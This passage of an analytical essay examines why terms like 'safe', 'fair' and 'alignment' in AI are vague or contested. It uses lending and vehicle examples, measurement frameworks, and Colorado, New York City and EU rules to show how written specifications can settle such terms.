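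They might also disagree about what counts as harm. Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from affecting its environment in an "undesirable or harmful way". An engineer who accepts this definition still has to decide whether a chatbot that makes people lonelier has affected them in an undesirable way. So distinguishing purpose from safety corrects a confusion, but it does not give "safe" a single standard.

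### What researchers mean by "alignment"

"Alignment" has several meanings of its own. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that go by this name:

- **Task reliability.** A system does what its developers or users want it to do.
- **Social judiciousness.** A system does not create or worsen harmful trends in society.
- **Takeover avoidance.** A highly capable future system does not pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

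Jha and colleagues argue that the ideals behind "safe" can compete, which suggests that the disagreement is not just ordinary ambiguity. Software that recommends videos may maximise clicks, as its developers want, yet encourage addiction. Training a model to make fewer false statements may reduce misinformation but also make the model more capable, and some researchers who fear an AI takeover object to increasing capabilities without other precautions.

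Jha and colleagues infer that no single ideal could unify the three, but this does not follow. A drug may help the heart and harm the kidneys, yet one idea of health covers both organs. Alignment could also be one ideal with several parts that researchers weight differently. The conflicts are also contingent, like the one over the vehicle system. For example, filtering a model's training data may reduce both social harms and the risk of takeover.

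Some of the disagreement is factual. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so Jha and colleagues conclude that researchers who prefer another ideal must find a takeover implausible. Many probably do. But someone might think a takeover fairly likely and still believe that we owe more to people whom AI is harming now, and more evidence about future AI would not settle that disagreement.

Other researchers may not have a worked-out conception to defend. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did not define values and instead relied heavily on people's preferences. Gallie required the parties to a contest to recognise one another's standards, which is hard if they have not stated their own.

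Some of the confusion could also come from a division between research communities, since people who rarely work together can easily give a word different meanings without noticing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

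But co-authorship records are only indirect evidence of what people mean. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so many probably know both vocabularies. People in the two fields also criticise each other. Roytburg and Miller report the complaint that concern about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people already suffering harm, and the reply that calls for "justice" can be hard to turn into engineering. People who argue like this have noticed that their priorities differ.

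### What counts as AI safety

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) recommends separating the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, such as one that depends on a controversial view of AI's place in human history. Critics could then reject that conception and develop a better one without giving up on safety.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad conception of AI safety, on which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They compare it with two narrower conceptions, one that restricts the field mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause and another that restricts it to the methods of safety engineering.

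They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. A good concept should help to reduce harm and explain why the field's central projects belong together. The focus on future catastrophes doesn't explain the grouping well, because much central work, such as making models robust against attack, concerns present systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. Hate speech and bomb-making instructions from language models also have the same cause, the texts used to train the models. Treating AI safety as a branch of engineering leaves out theoretical work, such as arguments about whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power.

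They argue on practical grounds that the name affects which projects get money and which experts advise governments. If "AI safety" covers only catastrophes, governments may not consult an expert on biased software, however much harm that person could prevent.

This dispute fits Gallie's account fairly well. Both sides value the name and can give reasons for their use of it. Separate names would not end the argument, because funders would still have to divide their money between the two kinds of research. Someone could also accept the goal of reducing harm but conclude the opposite, that work on catastrophes needs its own field because more familiar problems would otherwise crowd it out.

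Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such work would still come first if it did the most to reduce harm. But to judge that, funders would have to compare a small chance of catastrophe with the everyday harm from biased software. The broad conception determines which projects can compete for funding, but not how to weigh the harms they address.

"Safe" also leaves open which outcomes are harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that safety research generally takes the answer for granted. If we count both unequal error rates and unequally reliable flags as harms that a safe lending program must avoid, the fairness theorems apply to "safe" too. But the conflict between these requirements would come from "fair", and someone who counts only physical injuries as harms would avoid it.

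### Three kinds of vagueness in AI safety

Dobbe and colleagues treat disputes about safety as cases of vagueness. They link three philosophical positions to three standards, and each standard to a kind of feedback that developers might seek.

| Position | Standard | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism: there is a boundary, even if we do not know where | Metanormativism: there is a best choice, but we are uncertain about it | Preference learning |
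| Ontic incomparabilism: nothing in the world favours one definition over another | Value pluralism: no scheme can rank all human values | Refusal |
| Semantic indeterminism: a definition is only as settled as a community's agreement about it | Fuzziness: categories have degrees, which communities can revise | Equitable outcomes |

*Preference learning* means inferring what people value from what they do. If there is a right balance between pedestrians and passengers, developers might look for it in people's choices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines start out uncertain about human preferences and learn them from behaviour. Dobbe and colleagues object that relevant behaviour may be hard to observe, and that observing it may require surveillance. Another difficulty in the vehicle example is that car sales reveal what buyers want, but pedestrians who never buy a car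 have no influence on sales.

*Refusal* means rejecting a system as unsuitable. If every description of human values leaves something out, the people whose values are missing may want the system rejected rather than adjusted. Some critics take this view of facial recognition, and pedestrians could take the same view of the vehicle system. Dobbe and colleagues consider it an open question whether refusal alone can lead to a more just society.

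Developers who seek *equitable outcomes* choose a measurable definition and use it to find and reduce differences between groups. Dobbe and colleagues put research on fairness metrics in this category. In the vehicle example, developers might compare the risks to pedestrians and passengers. They would still need to choose the measure, so Dobbe and colleagues think developers also need to learn people's preferences and let them refuse.

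These links describe how researchers tend to think more than what the philosophy implies. Epistemicists such as Williamson think nobody can find the exact boundary of a heap, so their theory gives little reason to expect that studying behaviour will reveal the boundary of "safe". Someone who thinks two vehicle systems are incomparable has no more reason to refuse one than to accept it. A community could also agree to define safety by total deaths and ignore equality between groups.

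The three positions come from Chang, who presents them as rival responses to hard comparisons, such as whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo. Epistemicists say one was more creative or they were equally creative, even if we cannot tell which. Incomparabilists say neither was more creative and they were not equally creative. Only semantic indeterminists treat the comparison as a borderline case, so calling all three positions "theories of vagueness" uses "vagueness" much more broadly than Chang does.

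In this wide sense, "vagueness" covers both the officials' dispute about pedestrians and the choice between one in a million and one in 900,000. This obscures a practical difference, because a regulator can simply pick a limit near one in a million, whereas pedestrians can reasonably expect an argument for putting them at greater risk. Dobbe and colleagues draw a different distinction, between questions developers must resolve in advance for a system to operate successfully and questions they can leave to the people affected. This distinction concerns when to decide, and either kind of question could involve a threshold or a standard.

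### What "hard choices" adds

Dobbe and colleagues also borrow Chang's idea of parity. In their framework, a hard choice arises when two options matter to a comparable degree, but neither is better and they are not equal by any common measure. They extend the idea from one person's decision to groups with different interests and unequal power.

An undecided official may think the original and cautious systems are on a par. A pedestrian may think the original system is clearly worse, and a frequent driver may think it is clearly better. The pedestrian and the driver disagree, but neither finds the choice hard. "Hard choice" is therefore a better description of someone torn between standards than of two people who each firmly hold a different one.

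The framework is more useful for finding where developers make such choices, perhaps without noticing. It identifies a dilemma in each of four activities, which developers may have to revisit as they learn more.

| Activity | Dilemma | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the system | Include enough people, but still reach a decision | Do pedestrians help set the system's goals, and who decides if they disagree with car makers? |
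| Choosing what it represents | Leave out something important, or include something inappropriate | Should the system identify children, if this means collecting more images of them? |
| Optimizing it | Meet the specification, and also behave safely in use | If the system passes its tests on a track, does it also work on a crowded street? |
| Putting it into use | Let people leave (exit), or let them demand changes (voice) | Can pedestrians do either? |

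Having a say matters more to pedestrians than to drivers, because a driver who dislikes the system may be able to buy a different car, but a pedestrian cannot opt out of other people's cars. The technical decisions can also settle the officials' dispute before anyone has discussed it. For example, if engineers train the system to minimise total deaths, they have already adopted one official's rule.

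This adds to Gallie's account, which explains why people go on arguing but not when developers should consult them. Dobbe and colleagues want channels for dissent throughout development, because an objection may reveal that the specification itself is wrong. If no agreement emerges, they want developers to keep the option of not building the system. But in the example, building neither system would mean 40 more deaths a year than building the original, and 25 more than building the cautious one. If pedestrians and drivers still disagree after a full hearing, the framework has no rule for choosing between them.

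## What vague and contested terms require of a written specification

Contracts, technical standards and laws often use words such as "safe" and "fair", which engineers, auditors or courts then have to apply. The two officials could disagree about pedestrians for years, but nobody can build a vehicle to a specification that they read differently. What the writer should add to the word depends on whether it is vague or contested.

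### Settling a vague term

If everyone at the lender agrees that the groups' false positive rates should be close, and the only question is how close, the simplest remedy is a threshold, such as a maximum gap of two percentage points. Anyone can check whether the lender meets it, and the lender can predict the result. But a tiny change in the gap can reverse the verdict, so a lender at 2.1 points may tinker with its program or its figures until it gets to 2.0.

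A tolerance band makes the exact cutoff matter less. The policy could approve any gap below one point, reject any gap above three, and require an investigation in between. The one-point cutoff is as arbitrary as the two-point cutoff was, but a lender that crosses it faces an investigation instead of a rejection.

The writer can also name an official to decide borderline cases, who can consider things that nobody foresaw, such as a branch closure that distorted one month's figures. This makes decisions harder to predict, but a list of factors and a rule about who must prove what will help. Colorado's new rules on automated decisions use both. Companies must offer human review of an unfavourable decision if this is "commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules list factors such as the cost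 of a review and the possible harm to the consumer, and a company that declines to offer a review must support its decision with specific evidence.

### Settling a contested term

None of this would help the two analysts, who would ask which rates have to be within two points of each other. For a contested term, the specification has to state the standard it adopts. It should also give the reasons for that standard, identify who had the authority to choose it, and explain how people can reopen the choice. The lender's policy might read:

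> A lending model is fair if people who would repay face nearly the same risk of refusal in every ethnic group. The board chose this standard over one requiring flags to be equally reliable across groups because refused applicants in this region have few other lenders. The board will review the standard every three years, or sooner if anyone shows that this reason no longer holds.

The analyst who wants equally reliable flags will still disagree, but can now see what the board rejected and why. Critics can also check the board's stated reason, which would become weaker if three new lenders opened in the region. Because the policy specifies what would justify an early review, an opponent cannot demand one every month with the same arguments.

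The phrase "nearly the same" is still vague, so the policy also needs a threshold. The board should choose the standard before the threshold, because a two-point gap matters little between positive predictive values of 80% and 78% but a good deal between false positive rates of 3% and 1%.

### A fair lending model at four levels

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a four-level framework from political science to show where such choices enter an evaluation. The *background concept* is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. The *systematized concept* is the explicit definition someone selects from that range. A *measurement instrument* is a procedure for applying the definition, such as code or instructions for human annotators, and the *measurements* are the results.

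Here is the lender's policy at each level.

| Level | For "fair lending model" | Value choice | Vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Identical rules, equally reliable flags, equal error rates, access for groups that lenders once excluded, and so on | None yet, as the rival conceptions are all still there | Most of these ideas have borderline cases |
| Systematized concept | People who would repay face nearly the same risk of refusal in every ethnic group | The main one, since this definition excludes its rivals | How near is "nearly"? Does someone who repaid three months late count as having repaid? |
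| Measurement instrument | Code that sorts past borrowers by group, decides who repaid and calculates false positive rates | Smaller ones, such as whether to count people or loans | Cases that the instructions do not cover, such as a renegotiated loan |
| Measurement | Rates of 12% and 10% | None in the arithmetic | Whether two points is close enough, if nobody has set a limit |

Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept to an instrument. At the lender, this would happen if an engineer read "the model must be fair" and wrote a function that compares false positive rates. The function might work perfectly, but the most important decision, what "fair" means, would exist only in the code, where few borrowers or board members could find it. An explicit definition lets people who cannot read code argue about what the lender is measuring.

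The framework also includes contestedness among the things to check when judging whether a measurement is valid. Suppose a team wants to measure how often a chatbot demeans social groups, and decides to count certain patterns, such as comparing people to animals. People with disabilities might object that the list omits calling them "inspirational", which they find demeaning. Counting the listed patterns more carefully would not answer that objection.

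Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, point out that a measurement task specifies an amount, a population and the instances to examine, as well as a definition. For the lender, the amount could be a difference or a ratio, the population could be past borrowers or everyone who applies, and an instance could be a person or a loan. If a few customers in one group take out dozens of small loans and the program never flags them, counting loans will give that group a lower false positive rate than counting people would. Someone who wants to protect good borrowers should probably count people.

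Measurement adds a separate problem, which is ignorance rather than vagueness. With 500 good borrowers in each group, observed rates of 12% and 10% give a 95% interval for the true gap of about −2 to 6 points. The policy should therefore specify whether the estimate or the upper end of the interval must be under the limit. Using the upper end is stricter and requires a lot of data. If the observed rates were 11% and 10%, the lender would need records of about 7,200 good borrowers in each group to show by this test that the true gap was below two points.

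### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A lender that treats the analysts' dispute as vagueness may try to compromise by using an averaged score. Borrowers who saw only the equal-PPV program's score of 0.925 out of 1 could not tell that good borrowers in one group were four times as likely to be refused as those in the other.

A default metric makes the choice even harder to notice, because nobody has to pick the weights. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe how this can happen in hiring. Vendors may emphasise measures such as the four-fifths rule, while employers often receive only a high-level summary of the software they buy. An employer can then adopt the vendor's standard of fairness without knowing that there are others.

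Majority labels can also hide a choice. Developers often pay several people to label each example and keep the most common answer. This would be harmless for a borderline shade of teal, but stereotypes are different. Wallach and colleagues discuss two widely used tests for stereotypes in language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The tests' definitions do not settle whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, so annotators had to rely on their own views. Suppose 60% of annotators think that true generalisations are not stereotypes, 40% think that they are, and five randomly chosen annotators label each example. The minority's standard will prevail about 32% of the time, so the same kind of sentence will get different labels depending on who labelled it. Hiring more annotators per example would make the labels consistent, but only by eliminating the minority's standard.

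The opposite mistake is to treat a routine choice of cutoff as a political dispute. If the lender asked a citizens' panel to choose between limits of 2 and 2.1 points, the panel would have little to discuss, and the lender would have no limit until the panel finished. A company that dislikes limits could also delay them by calling each proposed number "contested".

Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether this is happening. Colorado's law applies to automated systems that "materially influence" decisions about loans, jobs and other important matters. The state's August 2026 draft rules offered two possible standards for that phrase, which looks merely vague, and asked the public which to adopt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). The rulemaking drew hundreds of comments. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan after seeing that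 a program has flagged the applicant and then studying the file. Both versions of the draft presumed that the program had influenced the decision, unless the lender could show otherwise. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at the October hearing supported this approach, while others wanted the test to be whether the officer had relied on the program.

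An official could settle part of this dispute, which concerns a borderline case, by giving a few examples. But a presumption also determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If the lender has to prove that its officer decided independently, some lenders will send unnecessary notices. If the applicant has to prove that the officer did not, some applicants will never learn that a program contributed to their refusal. People can reasonably disagree about which is worse, so the hearing was worthwhile.

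### Who chooses the metric under current laws

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to choosing a fairness metric. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The city council left the details to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the department revised its proposal in December 2022, held a hearing the following month, and decided that auditors must calculate the share of candidates selected in each sex and race category. The rule's text, in ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, also requires an "impact ratio" for each category, which compares its selection rate with that of the most-selected category.

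The agency therefore settled the contested question and left the vague one open. Employers have to publish the ratio, but the city has not fixed a minimum.

There are also rival measures to the one the agency chose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified. A tool selects the 50 qualified men, 25 of the qualified women and 25 unqualified women. The impact ratio is a perfect 1, although the tool rejects half of the qualified women and none of the qualified men. An analyst who wants equal error rates would call this tool unfair, but the audit would not reveal the unequal rates.

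The law has been in effect since July 2023, but enforcement has been weak. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted an audit report. We can't infer from that figure how many broke the law, because some may have concluded that it did not cover their software. But in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Enforcement may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

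Colorado has chosen no metric. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so existing discrimination law would have determined what counted. The state repealed the act before it took effect, and the replacement omits the earlier duty to take reasonable care against such discrimination, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) explains.

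The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is mainly about information and appeals. A lender whose program materially influences a refusal must describe the program's role to the applicant within 30 days. On request, the lender must also explain how to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person who can overrule the program. Lenders and developers remain liable under the state's discrimination laws. So a lender in Colorado picks its own fairness metric, and a court may later have to decide whether the results were discriminatory. The act lets a refused applicant correct a wrong income figure, but not challenge the lender's standard of fairness.

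The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Enforcement may start later because the AI company xAI has sued to block the act. xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file a motion, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

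The EU AI Act does not name a fairness metric either. It classes software for recruitment and assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how suppliers of recruitment software must use representative data, manage risks and have the system assessed, while employers must monitor its results. A supplier could meet these requirements and favour either of the analysts' metrics.

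Technical standards are meant to fill in such details. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. If a standard specified equal error rates, most suppliers would probably adopt them, and a committee of technical experts would in effect have made the value choice. If it only told suppliers to pick a suitable metric and document it, suppliers would make that choice themselves. The Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of the high-risk duties due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, because the standards were late.

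### "Fair" and "safe" in developers' specifications

Anthropic's constitution, a document released in January 2026 that sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives "broadly safe" a special meaning. A model is broadly safe if it does not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning, because a model could accept every correction from its developers and still give a patient dangerous advice. The constitution covers such harms under other headings. It includes fairness among the many values for the model to weigh but does not give "fair" a special meaning, and it generally uses ethical words in their ordinary sense.

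The fairness passage in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs the model to apply the same standards in similar contexts and to ignore irrelevant context. Like Hart's precept to treat like cases alike, it does not specify which differences are relevant.

That approach is sensible for a general-purpose assistant. Users may ask it to divide a restaurant bill, referee a family argument or edit a job reference, and no single metric would suit all three. But the approach is not enough for a lender that uses the same model to screen applicants. Both analysts could accept the instruction, so the lender has to supply its own standard.

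Research papers on aligning models with social expectations are often no more specific. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, collected 281 of them and had annotators record what behaviour each aimed to produce. The most common label was "underspecified", and the annotators noticed that papers used "safety" and "fairness" in quite different ways. They based the labels on titles and abstracts, so some papers may have been more specific in the full text.

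### Does a contested term call for a vote?

The fact that "fair" is contested shows only that somebody has to choose between standards, not who should choose. Many people nonetheless conclude from it that the public, or at least the people affected, should decide what "fair" requires. Dobbe and colleagues' call for deliberation is an example.

Whether a term is essentially contested or only vague does not seem to settle whether defining it requires a democratic decision. Art was one of Gallie's main examples of an essentially contested concept, yet hardly anyone thinks a museum must hold a vote before it hangs a painting. "Adult" is only vague, and a voting age of 18 is one way of making it precise. An age of 17 or 19 might have done as well, but few people would let an appointed official change it.

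The difference between the voting age and the museum is probably power. The voting age determines who has a say in making laws that everyone must obey, while someone who dislikes the museum's choices can stay at home. This suggests a better argument for involving borrowers, that people should have some control over rules that seriously affect them and that they cannot easily avoid. The argument is stronger where one lender dominates a region than where there are twenty. It would apply even if everybody agreed on what "fair" meant.

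Another argument is that affected people know things that experts miss. This is the main reason Wallach and colleagues give for widening the debate, and the objection to "inspirational" illustrates it. This argument supports asking people, but not necessarily letting them decide. The team could add the missing pattern to its list without giving anyone a vote. Colorado works roughly this way. Its attorney general must invite written comments and hold at least one public hearing before adopting rules, but then decides.

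Voting could also let a majority choose a metric at a minority's expense. Suppose the group with the higher default rate is a small minority, and the lender's customers vote on the metric. The majority might well choose equal PPVs, which would make good borrowers in the minority more likely to be refused and spare everyone else the cost of extra defaults. A defender of deliberation can reply that people should have to give reasons before they vote, or that the minority should have a veto. A court could instead protect the minority by enforcing a right against discrimination, but its judges would need a view about what discrimination is.

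People may disagree about these procedures as much as they do about the metrics, and voting on which procedure to use would do little to resolve the disagreement. In practice, a legislature, a regulator or a company's board already has the authority to decide, though critics can argue that someone else should have it. Because the meaning of "fair" is contested, whoever decides has a reason to explain the choice to the people it disadvantages.
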